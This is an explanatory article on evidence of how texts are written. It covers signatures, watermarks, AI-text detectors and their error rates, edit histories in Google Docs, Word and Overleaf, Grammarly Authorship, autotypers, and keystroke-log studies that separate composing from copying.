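# Verifying how a text was produced: edit histories, keystroke logs, laboratory notebooks and research provenance

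## What signatures, watermarks and process records can each show

Process evidence is any record that someone makes while producing a text or a piece of research and later offers as proof of how the work was done. Examples include a word processor's edit history, which stores insertions, deletions and saved versions, and a keystroke log, which lists each key a writer pressed and when. Laboratory notebooks are also process evidence, as are provenance trails, which are linked records of the data, code, people and steps that led to a result.

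Demand for process records grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made fluent prose easy to produce. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 contained text that a language model had written or altered. Other responses include digital signatures, watermarks and AI detectors. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make for a given file. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model puts into its word choices so that software can recognise its output later. An AI detector estimates from the finished text alone whether a model wrote it. These tools and process records provide evidence about different things, although people often discuss them as rivals.

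### Four claims in "I wrote this"

Suppose a plant biologist submits a paper reporting that a soil fungus slows the growth of bean seedlings. When she says "I wrote this", she makes four claims. The first is that she endorses the text and will answer for it. The second is that a human, not a model, chose the words. The third is that she did the intellectual work of posing the question, planning the comparison and interpreting the numbers. The fourth is that the research took place, meaning that somebody grew the beans and measured them.

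Some of these claims can be true when others are false. The biologist may have run the experiment and worked out the argument, then had a model turn her notes into prose. A ghostwritten paper is worded by a human, but the intellectual work isn't the named author's. A researcher who invents measurements can still type every sentence unaided. The rules in force determine which of these failures matter. Many journals let authors use a model to improve readability, while some admissions offices forbid any use.

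A genuine signature can endorse a false account of how a text was produced. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme whose applicants sign a statement about the help they received. Since 2023 that statement has ruled out generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, the commercial detector GPTZero labelled at least one essay from 56% of applicants as AI-written with high confidence. At the same setting it flagged about 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT, so false alarms explain very little of the 56%. Many applicants apparently signed statements that were false.

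| | A named person endorses the text | A human chose the words | This person did the intellectual work | The research took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes, if the key is really theirs and only theirs | No | No | No |
| Watermark | No | Can count against the claim, never for it | No | No |
| AI detector | No | An estimate, with errors both ways | No | No |
| Process record | Weakly, through the account that made it | In part: typing, pasting and revising | In part: drafts, notes, abandoned ideas | In part, if it includes raw data and code |

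Hao (2026) points out in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that finding a watermark shows that a model that adds watermarks generated the text, but finding none does not show that a human wrote it. The writer may have used a model that does not add them, or removed the watermark by paraphrasing. Process records are relevant to more of the claims in the table than any other evidence, but they cannot settle any of them alone.

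### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length, such as the PDF of the biologist's finished paper, into a short string of fixed length, often 64 characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but if she moves one comma, the hash changes beyond recognition. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from its hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly build a different file that matches it. The hash therefore identifies that exact version of the paper.

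To sign a paper, a researcher needs a private key and a public key. Her software computes a hash of the file and combines it with the private key to produce the digital signature. The journal checks the signature against the file with her public key. A successful check means that the signer held her private key and that nobody has altered the file since. The journal still needs evidence that the key is hers, usually a certificate from an organisation that verified her identity. The check would also succeed if a model had generated the paper from a one-line prompt.

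A trusted timestamp adds a date that does not depend on the researcher's word or her computer's clock. She sends only the paper's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together with its own key. Anyone with the file can later recompute the hash and confirm that this exact file existed by the stamped date, though it could be years older. If she stamps her spreadsheet of seedling heights on the day she measures them, she cannot change the numbers in June and pass the new file off as the original. The stamp does not show that the measurements are real. Stamping each draft of the paper would not prove that she wrote it, because a model can generate six drafts in minutes and a cheat can stamp them one at a time over six weeks.

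### How often AI detectors err on academic writing

A detector can wrongly flag a human text or miss an AI one. Its false rejection rate is the share of honest writers it wrongly flags, and for the better commercial products this rate is very low on untouched academic prose. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on 5,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged one. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by either product on 200 human texts, including research abstracts. Zero flags in 306 abstracts is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Published abstracts are also easier to classify if the detector was trained on them, and outsiders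 cannot tell whether it was.

Other products do far worse. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, ran three popular tools on 72 abstracts published by 2021. GPTZero flagged none, ZeroGPT flagged 16.7% and DetectGPT flagged 31.9%. At least one of the three flagged 44% of the abstracts. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, found an even wider spread. They used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of English, each in versions from before and after professional human editing. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 publicly available detectors had false-flag rates from 0% to 100%. The editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. They ran the detectors off the shelf and did not include Pangram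 or GPTZero, so the results are a good reason not to trust an arbitrary detector but weak evidence of how the best ones perform.

Detectors with low false-flag rates miss more machine-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite *PNAS* abstracts by reducing each one to its key points and expanding these again. The detector Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer as fully human. To see why, they trained their own detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and the vocabulary of those rewrites had shifted further from its predecessors' than any other version's had. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained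 on all 23 model versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram has since retired the version they tested, so its exact figures are out of date, but the trade-off between false flags and misses probably remains.

All those rewrites reported real research by the scientists who had signed the originals. A correct flag on one of them would not show who did the thinking or whether the experiments happened.

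That gap matters most for AI polishing. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts, giving it only the abstract. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Next they ran all the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text so that detectors pass it. These included abstracts that the model had written from scratch using the article. Fewer than 4% were still flagged. The prompt asked for more than grammar correction, and they did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so the results may somewhat overstate the contrast. Even so, an author who openly uses a model for style is more likely to be flagged than one who disguises a fully generated text.

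The most often quoted figure predates all of these tests and comes from a 2023 paper by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and almost none of the American ones. According to Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning that their word sequences were highly predictable to a language model, as those of much AI text are.

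Newer tests have found less bias, though the results are mixed. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the same 91 essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector. It flagged 23.1% of them and none of the American essays, which is still a serious gap, but its scores were hardly related to how predictable the text was. In Czech, the researchers found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones.

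Results for AI-polished text conflict. In Pratama's test, GPTZero rated 25% of polished abstracts by non-native authors as entirely AI, compared with 11% for native authors. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, report that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of polished dermatology letters whatever the authors' language background. Both studies inferred language from where authors worked. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise this method because many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language. The 61% figure is best read as a finding about seven detectors in 2023. Non-native writers may still fare worse with some detectors, and they are more likely to have polished text flagged if, as Pratama argues, they rely more on models for their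 English.

### From the finished text to its making

A plagiarism checker can find the source that a student copied, and a hearing can then compare the two passages. An AI-generated essay usually has no such source, and a detector's score doesn't give the accused student anything specific to answer. Mixed texts are even harder to assess. Hao judges that no generally applicable method can identify writing in which a person has reworked a model's draft, and much real writing is now produced this way. Karr and colleagues conclude that an institution should consider any flag alongside the drafting history before it acts.

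Some of the most vocal advocates of this shift have a commercial interest in it. Condrey (2026), who works for a company in the field, argues in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* that detectors face a hard limit as model text comes to resemble human text, and that verification should turn to the act of writing. Goldbach (2026), who founded a firm that sells writing-process tools, repeats the 61% figure without its date in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. He also argues that a paraphrasing tool cannot fake a history of drafts, but autotypers, programs that enter a finished text gradually so that it appears typed, are built to do so. The independent tests support the claim that detectors are weak, but they do not show that verifying the writing process works.

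Institutions differ on whether to use AI-text detectors. Goldbach cites a business school at Indiana University that no longer approves them for use. Nakajima and Mizuno recount that the AI conference NeurIPS screened every submission to its 2026 position-paper track with the detector Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

### Judging a record

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Pangram labelled 99.98% of the human abstracts as human, but also 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites. A "human" label is therefore about 15 times more likely for a human abstract than for a GPT-5 rewrite, and for an editor choosing between those two explanations, it multiplies the prior odds of human authorship by about 15. If the alternative is Muse-Glimmer, the factor falls to 1.25 and the label is almost no evidence. The same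 reasoning applies to process records. An honest biologist would leave behind six weeks of drafts, but they support her claim only to the extent that a dishonest one would have been less likely to produce them.

The reliability of a process record depends on who makes it, who keeps it and what it can capture. A biologist may write the record in her own notebook, or software she does not control may create it. If she keeps the file on her own laptop, she can edit it. A copy on a university server is harder for her to alter, but she then depends on the university to produce it. Every recording method also misses some activity. A word processor stores what enters the document, but not the use of a phone next to the keyboard.

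Some records are much harder to forge than others. Faking a typing history with an autotyper may take only an evening, whereas faking an experiment may require instrument files, purchase orders and colleagues' recollections that all agree with one another. Records can also reveal private information about writers, including honest ones. Drafts expose half-formed ideas and working hours, and keystroke timing can help to identify a person or hint at a disability.

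## Edit histories in word processors

Online word processors keep an edit history automatically, so many writers have a record of their process without planning to make one. Somers (2014), in *How I Reverse Engineered Google Docs To Play Back Any Document’s Keystrokes*, suggests that Google stores a document as a series of tiny changes so that several people can edit it at once. The companies that make these word processors did not design the histories to prove authorship.

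### How typing becomes a history

When the plant biologist types in a Google Doc, her browser turns each change into a short instruction and sends it to Google's server. Somers, a writer and programmer, typed a full stop near the start of a document and inspected the resulting instruction. It contained the type of change (an insertion), the position (24) and the text to insert (the full stop). An instruction to delete text contains the positions of the characters to remove.

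Roussev and McCulley (2016), in *Forensic analysis of cloud-native artifacts*, decoded the log of these instructions. Each entry also holds the time, the ID of the account that made the change, a revision number and an identifier for the editing session. The browser sends updates as often as every 150 milliseconds, depending on typing speed, so one entry may contain several letters. When they typed "Test document", the last entry held "ent". An edit history is therefore coarser than a keystroke log, and it leaves out key presses that don't change the document, such as the arrow keys.

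To show an earlier version, the software replays the log up to the chosen moment. It can start from the empty document or from a stored snapshot. A simplified log for one sentence of the biologist's paper might look like this:

| Log entry | Text after the software applies it |
|---|---|
| Insert "The bean grew" at position 1 | The bean grew |
| Insert "s" at position 9 | The beans grew |
| Delete positions 11 to 14 | The beans |
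| Insert "died" at position 11 | The beans died |

The real log would spread the words in the first row over several entries if she typed them, but could record them in one if she pasted them. The fields that Roussev and McCulley decoded include a source address for pictures but none for text, although they describe their list as incomplete. A reader of the log usually has to infer a paste from the amount of text added at once, since nobody can type a thousand words in a fraction of a second.

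### What authors can see, delete and lose

The list of versions that Google shows an author is much coarser than the log. One magazine article that Somers drafted in Google Docs had 39,154 revisions, but he recalled that the visible list for such a document ran to a hundred versions at most. Roussev and McCulley had a working document with over 5,100 small revisions and only six visible versions. The editor groups changes to make the list readable, and Google (2010) added an option to expand the groups into finer steps.

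A gap in a Google file's revision list is weak evidence that the author removed something, because detail can disappear from the list without anyone hiding it. According to Google's current help page, *Find what's changed in a file*, the system may merge revisions, though authors can protect up to 40 versions of a document by naming them. Programs that request the list through Google's official interface may receive even less, since Google warns developers that the response can omit the oldest revisions of frequently edited files.

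Only people with permission to edit a document, such as colleagues, can see its history, and they can see all of it. A PDF sent to a journal does not include the history. Somers found that people were surprised, and a little unnerved, to learn how much they had been sharing.

In 2016 Roussev and McCulley concluded that users could not destroy the editing history of a document they kept. Even restoring an old version only added another entry to the log. Google now lets the owner of a document in a personal account permanently delete every version she has not named, or only those up to a chosen point. It does not offer this option for work and school accounts, so a history that looks complete is somewhat better evidence in a university account than in a personal one.

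A copy of a file also starts without the original's edit history, according to SlashGear's *How To Remove Version History In Google Docs*. Google (2017) announced a change that lets comments and suggested edits carry over to a copy, where they are marked as coming from the original, but the record of earlier typing stays in the old file. If the biologist makes a clean copy for submission and deletes the original, she loses her evidence of how she wrote the text.

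Google holds the master log and account records, such as sign-ins, that readers of the document cannot normally inspect. The biologist cannot rewrite an entry from last month, but she depends on Google to keep the log readable. Roussev and McCulley point out that these logs have no standard format, so even a saved copy may become hard to interpret once Google's software changes.

### Microsoft Word and Overleaf

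Microsoft Word keeps much less edit history when an author saves a file only on her own computer. The file holds the current text, any tracked changes she has not accepted or rejected, and a few summary figures, including a rough total of minutes spent editing. She can alter those figures because she controls the file. If she stores it in Microsoft's OneDrive or SharePoint, the server also keeps dated versions she can open and compare.

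Roussev and McCulley took a preliminary look at the browser version of Word. It sent small updates continuously to the server and offered users fine-grained versions. They had retrieved the underlying log from Google Docs but did not find a way to do the same with Word, though they thought one probably existed.

Overleaf is an online editor for LaTeX, a typesetting language common in mathematics and physics. It stores a project's history on its own servers and shows which collaborator inserted or deleted a passage. How far back a user can look depends on the subscription, and a downloaded project does not include the history. Courts can consider such records, as one did with Overleaf's in the dispute over who wrote the Bitcoin white paper.

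A biologist may draft a paper's methods section in Google Docs, a co-author may revise it in a Word attachment, and a student may then move it into Overleaf. The Word and Overleaf histories each begin with a large block of existing text. Large pastes are therefore ordinary in collaborative research writing, and the authors can reconstruct how the text was written only if they have kept the earlier files.

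### Replays and summaries

Somers built Draftback, a browser extension that plays back the edits to a Google Doc. It requests all the revisions from the same internal service that supplies Google's own history panel and applies them in order, so it works even on documents that people wrote before installing it. A chart shows when each change happened and where in the document. For one of Somers's own articles, the chart showed that he added thousands of words of notes early, then made a slow pass over the opening and two faster passes further down.

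Somers hoped that readers would use the extension to watch good writers struggle with their sentences, but Draftback now describes itself as mostly a tool for teachers who want to detect plagiarism and the use of ChatGPT. It reports more than 500,000 users.

Replaying a long essay takes time, so newer tools also summarise the log. They may report the number of large insertions, the amount of deleted text and the minutes spent writing. The minutes depend on how a tool treats pauses. Suppose a log has entries at 10:00, 10:03 and 10:45. A tool that treats any gap over ten minutes as a break counts three minutes of work, while one that allows gaps of up to an hour counts 45. The log would be the same whether the writer spent the long gap reading a source, eating lunch or consulting a chatbot.

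### Grammarly Authorship

Authorship, a tool from the writing-assistance company Grammarly, records where text comes from as it enters the document, which a later replay of Google's log cannot do. The tool runs in the writer's browser or on her computer, so it can monitor the clipboard and distinguish pasted text from typed text. Grammarly (2025) states in its *Instructor's Guide to Grammarly Authorship* that this method does not estimate whether prose sounds like AI and so involves no "algorithmic bias". The company released a test version for Google Docs in October 2024 and later added support for Microsoft Word.

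Grammarly's tool labels each passage by its origin, such as typed, copied from a website or "AI-generated", which means that the writer pasted it from a chatbot the tool recognises. It uses "copied from an unknown source" for pasted text whose source it cannot identify, and "untracked text" for text entered while recording was off. In Google Docs, the tool cannot identify sources outside the browser, so if a student drafts in Word and pastes the result into Google Docs, it labels her own prose as copied from an unknown source. Grammarly tells instructors that this label does not imply wrongdoing.

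An instructor who reads only the summary figures could also badly misjudge how the wording came about. In one sample report in the guide, 81% of the text falls under "Typed by a human", but that includes 48% that the writer typed and then had an AI tool rephrase, and only 13% that she typed and left without Grammarly's changes. Another sample chart has a category for an "unnatural typing pattern", which seems to require a judgement about how someone typed as well as a record of the clipboard.

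*Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* describes further problems that Anna Mills, a college writing teacher, found when she tried the tool shortly before its public release in 2024. The tool labelled both text she dictated and text she pasted from Claude "unverified". When she wrote a passage herself, had ChatGPT revise it and pasted the result back, the tool labelled it "AI generated". Mills wanted that label to read "Pasted from ChatGPT", which was all the tool had detected. She also noted that AI text retyped by hand would count as human.

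Mills reports in *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* that the public version recognised text from Claude but still marked dictated text as pasted from another source. That error matters most for students who dictate because they find typing difficult. Grammarly may have since corrected it.

Mills still preferred this kind of record to statistical AI detection. The writer sees the report first and decides whether to share it, and retyping a chatbot's essay takes time that the student might as well spend writing. Grammarly advertises a 96% fall in academic integrity violations at Rowan-Cabarrus Community College after the college adopted its products. Without a comparison college, the figure doesn't show whether students cheated less or staff missed more of the cheating.

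### One large paste

Suppose a student submits a 1,500-word essay as a Google Doc. The history shows an empty document at 11:50 p.m., a single insertion of 1,460 words two minutes later, and then 15 minutes of small corrections. The instructor can be fairly sure that the student did not compose the essay in this document. Several explanations remain, and different records would help to distinguish them.

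| Explanation | Honest? | Further record |
|---|---|---|
| She wrote it in another program or an earlier document | Yes | The earlier file, with its dates and its own edit history |
| She dictated it | Yes | The recording or raw transcript, including misheard words |
| She wrote it by hand and then scanned it | Yes | The pages, with crossings-out and notes |
| She wrote a draft and had a model correct it | Depends on the course rules | Her draft and the full chat session |
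| A model wrote the essay | No, unless the rules allow it | The prompts and the model's first output |
| Another person wrote it | No | The file's original author and the messages that came with it |

A large insertion may come from something other than a paste. Google's list of new features for 2026 includes tools for drafting a document with its Gemini model and, on phones, for creating a structured document by voice.

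Suppose that 10 students in a class of 100 cheat on an essay, and 6 of them paste the finished text into the document. Of the 90 honest students, 18 also paste their essays because they like to write elsewhere. The instructor sees 24 large pastes, and 6 of them, or 25%, come from students who cheated. A large paste therefore raises the probability that a student cheated from 10% to 25%, which may justify a question but is far from proof.

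The instructor now asks all 24 students for an earlier file. Suppose 15 of the 18 honest students have one and the other 3 do not, perhaps because they deleted it, while 1 of the 6 cheats produces a convincing fake. Then 1 of the 16 students with a file cheated, compared with 5 of the 8 without one. Punishing every student without a file would still punish 3 honest students.

A draft whose edit history began before the instructor questioned the work is stronger evidence that the student wrote it than one that appeared afterward. The absence of a saved chat with a language model is weak evidence, because the student may have deleted the conversation or never had one.

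### Autotypers

Students who cheat have a reason to avoid large pastes once they learn that teachers look for them. In June 2026, Dana Goldstein reported for the *New York Times* on companies that sell students a way to do so. The Oman Observer reprinted the investigation as *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026).

Autotypers type at roughly human speed and add invented typos, deletions and revisions. One company promises that its program will keep typing while the student is away from the screen. Sellers advertise autotypers on TikTok and YouTube, sometimes without labelling the videos as advertisements. They often promote these tools alongside humanizers, so that an essay can pass both an AI detector and a check of its edit history.

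An autotyper can succeed because Google's log records changes to the text, not who or what pressed the keys. A program and a person inserting the letter "b" can produce the same kind of entry, with the same account and a genuine time. This leaves open whether the rhythm of single keystrokes can distinguish the two. Autotypers also weaken Mills's argument about effort, because the student no longer has to retype the essay.

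In the invented class of 100, suppose that 4 of the 6 cheats who pasted switch to autotypers. The instructor now sees 20 large pastes, 18 from honest students and 2 from cheats. Cheats make up 10% of this group, the same as in the whole class, so a large paste is no longer evidence of cheating. A gradual history is no longer evidence of honesty either, because 72 honest students and 8 cheats now have one, and the share of cheats is also 10%. An instructor who kept accusing students with large pastes would mostly be accusing honest students who write in another program.

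Some companies sell both the checks and ways to evade them. Besides Authorship, Grammarly's app offers tools to generate text, humanize it and replace phrases that might set off a detector. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that GPTZero, whose detector many institutions use, can also write a complete paper with citations in seconds. Goldstein found many honest students willing to pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work.

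Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's parent company Superhuman, told Goldstein that the race between detection and evasion is "ultimately, a dead end". Maxwell expects people to produce most future writing with AI and estimated that cheating makes up about 10% of students' AI use. George Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College, was more troubled by apps marketed as help than by those openly marketed for cheating. The investigation is good evidence that a market for forged histories exists, but weaker evidence of how well the forgeries work, because it relies on sellers' promises rather than tests.

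### What a history shows when people can forge it

The dates in an edit history are still useful. Google's server adds entries as changes arrive, so a student who starts an autotyper on Sunday night cannot create a history that began three weeks earlier. This hinders a student who turns to a model the night before a deadline, but not one who starts forging the history early.

An edit history also shows which account made each change. If three people wrote a paper, the history can help settle who drafted the discussion and who deleted a paragraph on side effects, provided that they used their own accounts and nobody was typing up someone else's words. Disputes about credit among co-authors often depend on these details. Autotypers pose little threat to this evidence unless a co-author was preparing for a dispute from the start.

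Evidence from other people makes an edit history harder to fake. Suppose a biologist's supervisor comments on 3 May that the control plants got less light. The biologist rewrites the methods section on 5 May and adds new measurements to a table on 9 May. To forge this history, she would need matching data and either the supervisor's cooperation or access to the supervisor's account, not just random typos and a few deleted phrases.

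The content of the revisions can also help show whether the typist composed the text. Somers showed how he built one of his own paragraphs over many separate visits, partly with a phrase he moved from elsewhere in the document. If an essay grows steadily from the first word to the last, with only spelling corrections, its history is weaker evidence that the typist composed it. This does not show cheating, since some people plan on paper and then write straight through. Revisions can also be faked, because a language model can write false intermediate drafts for an autotyper to enter. An examiner can learn more by asking the author about a specific revision, such as why she dropped an argument on the second day, and judging whether her answer fits the text.

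The value of an edit history as evidence depends on who might have forged it and why. An author who had no reason to expect a dispute is unlikely to have faked months of revisions, so her history can be strong evidence in her defence. But a university that requires every student to submit a history of gradual typing gives cheats a reason to fake one.

### Replay as a teaching aid

Replay began with a complaint about how writing is taught. Eugene Wei quotes an interview in which Somers argued that teachers know how to improve a violinist or a baseball pitcher but not a writer. A music teacher can correct a student's fingers during a performance, while a writing teacher usually sees only the finished essay. Watching a student write would probably disturb the writing, but a replay lets teacher and student review the process afterwards.

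In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Gortmaker (2026) draws the argument from two years of classes, including small seminars and a lecture course with 70 students. Gortmaker uses Process Feedback, a free extension by the computer scientist Badri Adhikari that analyses drafting and revision in Google Docs. Gortmaker argues that moving essays into the classroom to keep AI out leaves less time for revision and discussion, and that oral examinations may suit only teachers with few students. Seeing the drafting process can support both a policy on AI and a conversation about how the student writes.

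That is one teacher's experience, not a controlled trial, so it cannot show that students learned more or cheated less. Forgery also weakens the teaching argument less than the policing one, because a student gains little from advice on revisions that a program invented. Mills asks students to share their Authorship report but not the full replay, which might make them self-conscious about rough drafts, and lets those who object arrange an alternative such as a conference. She has also planned to have students annotate the report, explaining what they did at each stage and where AI influenced the text.

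## How typing differs between composing and copying

Unlike most edit histories, a keystroke log records the time of every key press, often to the millisecond. Composing a sentence makes different demands on a person than copying one, and several research teams have tested whether software can detect the difference from the log.

### Planning, wording and revising

In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes published an influential model that divides writing into three activities: planning what to say, putting it into words and revising the result. Writers move back and forth among these activities, and may realise halfway through a sentence that the previous paragraph is wrong. A later version adds the physical work of typing as a separate activity.

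Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, link patterns in a keystroke log to different writing activities. Long pauses at the start of a session and between sentences suggest planning. Unbroken typing suggests that the writer is putting an idea into words with little difficulty. Pauses inside a word have more to do with spelling and finger movements, while jumps back to an earlier passage suggest revising.

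Someone who copies a text only has to read a few words, hold them in memory and type them. The theory therefore predicts that she will pause less between sentences, delete less and rarely go back. These predictions concern averages, and no single pause proves that a writer was planning, since she may have stopped to answer the phone.

### What researchers measure in a log

*Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* (Thibault and Sorokin, 2024) proposes a standard log format for classrooms. A typical entry contains the key pressed (such as "v"), the event "keyDown", a time in milliseconds, and ID numbers for the writer and the course. Another entry marks the key's release. The hold time is how long a key stays down, and the inter-keystroke interval is the time between one key press and the next.

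Suppose the biologist composes the sentence "Treated seedlings grew more slowly." and an assistant later retypes it from a printout. Simplified logs of the two sessions might look like this:

| Typist | Pause before | Keys pressed | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | – | Types "The seedlings grew" | The seedlings grew |
| Biologist | 4.1 s | Types "less" after a space | The seedlings grew less |
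| Biologist | 2.6 s | Deletes "less", types "more slowly." | The seedlings grew more slowly. |
| Biologist | 3.2 s | Goes back and replaces "The" with "Treated" | Treated seedlings grew more slowly. |
| Assistant | – | Types "Treated seedlings" | Treated seedlings |
| Assistant | 0.7 s | Types "grew mi" after a space | Treated seedlings grew mi |
| Assistant | 0.3 s | Deletes "i", types "ore slowly." | Treated seedlings grew more slowly. |

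Both sessions end with the same 35 characters. The biologist typed 42 characters to produce them, so the final text is 83% as long as everything she typed. The assistant typed 36, so the figure for that session is 97%. Researchers call this figure the product-process ratio.

They also divide typing into bursts. A P-burst ends with a pause and an R-burst ends with a revision. According to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), researchers conventionally treat pauses of about two seconds or more as signs of planning, and shorter ones as part of typing. By that threshold, the biologist typed four P-bursts and the assistant typed one. The biologist also inserted a word away from the end of the text, which suggests a second thought about the content. The assistant's only deletion corrected a typo.

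A single sentence is too short to judge from, so a program calculates dozens of such features over a whole session, including the average pause before words and before sentences. It then learns from labelled examples which combinations are typical of composing and which of copying.

### Retyped essays

The most accurate result so far comes from Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*. Before ChatGPT's release, they paid 4,992 people in the United States to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes, using prompts from a retired college admissions test. They then paid other people to retype 500 of the better essays word for word, with the original shown beside the typing area.

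The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 70% of the 1,000 logs. It classified 297 of the remaining 300 correctly, or 99%. The study did not use repeated sessions by the same people, so this was a test on unseen writers. On average, the two groups typed very differently:

| Average per session | Composed | Retyped |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause, ignoring those under 0.2 s | 1.65 s | 0.75 s |
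| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Number of pauses inside words | 409 | 765 |
| Product-process ratio | 82% | 95% |

People who retyped an essay paused inside words more often than people who composed one, which Crossley and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. Someone copying a text may reach the end of what they remember in the middle of a word and have to look back at the source.

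Honest writers also varied a great deal. The standard deviation for inserted characters was 344, larger than the average, so many people who composed their essays inserted very little. The researchers describe mistakes in which the program flagged honest writers who had made almost no insertions or deletions. These writers may have planned each sentence in their heads. The researchers also suggest that these writers may have used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that was already available, in which case the program was right to flag them.

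The 99% figure probably overstates how well the method would detect students who cheat. One group composed and another copied, at different times, and the copyists were told to reproduce a text exactly. Unlike such students, they had no reason to hide that they were copying.

Crossley and colleagues also describe two smaller studies from 2019. One used short emails and copies of a single fable, typed by 36 people, and correctly classified 78% of the texts as composed or copied. In the other, 62 people wrote an essay, retyped it and then retyped someone else's. They typed more slowly, in shorter bursts and with longer pauses when they composed. Because the same people did all three tasks, differences in typing skill between groups cannot explain that result. The contrast therefore seems real, even if 99% is too high an estimate of how reliably software can detect it.

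### Paraphrased AI answers

A student can also paraphrase a chatbot's answer as she types. Paraphrasing involves some of the work of composing, such as choosing words, so it should be harder than retyping to distinguish from composing.

In an early experiment on AI-assisted writing, Kundu and colleagues had 40 students answer questions unaided and then with tools such as ChatGPT. They combined the logs with two older collections and used TypeNet, a neural network that other researchers had built to recognise people by their typing. On unseen writers, TypeNet classified at most 67% of the writing correctly and wrongly flagged about 40% of honest writing.

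Some of the same researchers got much better results a year later. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) added data from 90 students who first answered questions unaided and then paraphrased a chatbot's answers. They also tried simpler models made of many small decision trees. They report in the introduction that a model combining keystrokes with features of the text had F1 scores from 64% to 96% on unseen writers and texts.

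An F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that someone really copied, and recall is the share of copied texts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector's F1 score depends on what share of the texts it checks are copied. Suppose a detector checks 100 copied texts and 100 honest ones, and flags 80 of the copied texts and 10 of the honest ones. Its precision is 80 out of 90, or 89%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 score is 84%. If the same detector checks 100 copied texts and 900 honest ones, it will flag 80 copied texts and 90 honest ones, so its precision falls to 47% and its F1 score to 59%. Half the texts in Crossley and colleagues' experiment were copies, but most classes should contain far fewer, so a detector with a high F1 score in the experiment can still lead to many false accusations in a class.

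The detailed results in Mehta and colleagues' paper show how much the score depends on the test:

| Test | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen writers, all four collections pooled | Decision trees | 97% |
| Students who composed or retyped ChatGPT's answers | Decision trees | 91% |
| Students who composed or paraphrased AI answers | TypeNet | 87% |
| All of these students, after training only on the older collections | Decision trees | 72% |

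About three-quarters of the people in the pooled test came from the older collections, in which nobody used AI. They retyped their own earlier texts or parts of a speech by Steve Jobs. The tests on retyping and paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers used separate stretches of typing for training and testing, but the same writers may have appeared in both. Even so, TypeNet misclassified about 17% of the honest answers in the paraphrasing test.

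The last row is closest to the situation of a university that buys a detector trained on other people's data. For that test, the paper gives an error rate of 94.9%, which it defines as the share of copied texts that the detector missed. That cannot be right if the F1 score of 72% refers to copied texts, because a detector that catches only 5% of them cannot score above about 10%. Either the 72% measures how well the model recognised honest writing, or the 94.9% is the share of honest texts it flagged. In both cases, the model put nearly every text in one category, which is not apparent from the F1 score.

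Two choices in the experiment may also have made detection easier. The students always wrote unaided first and with AI second, so practice may explain some of the difference. The decision-tree models received facts about the text, such as the number of spelling mistakes, as well as typing data, so their accuracy does not come from typing alone.

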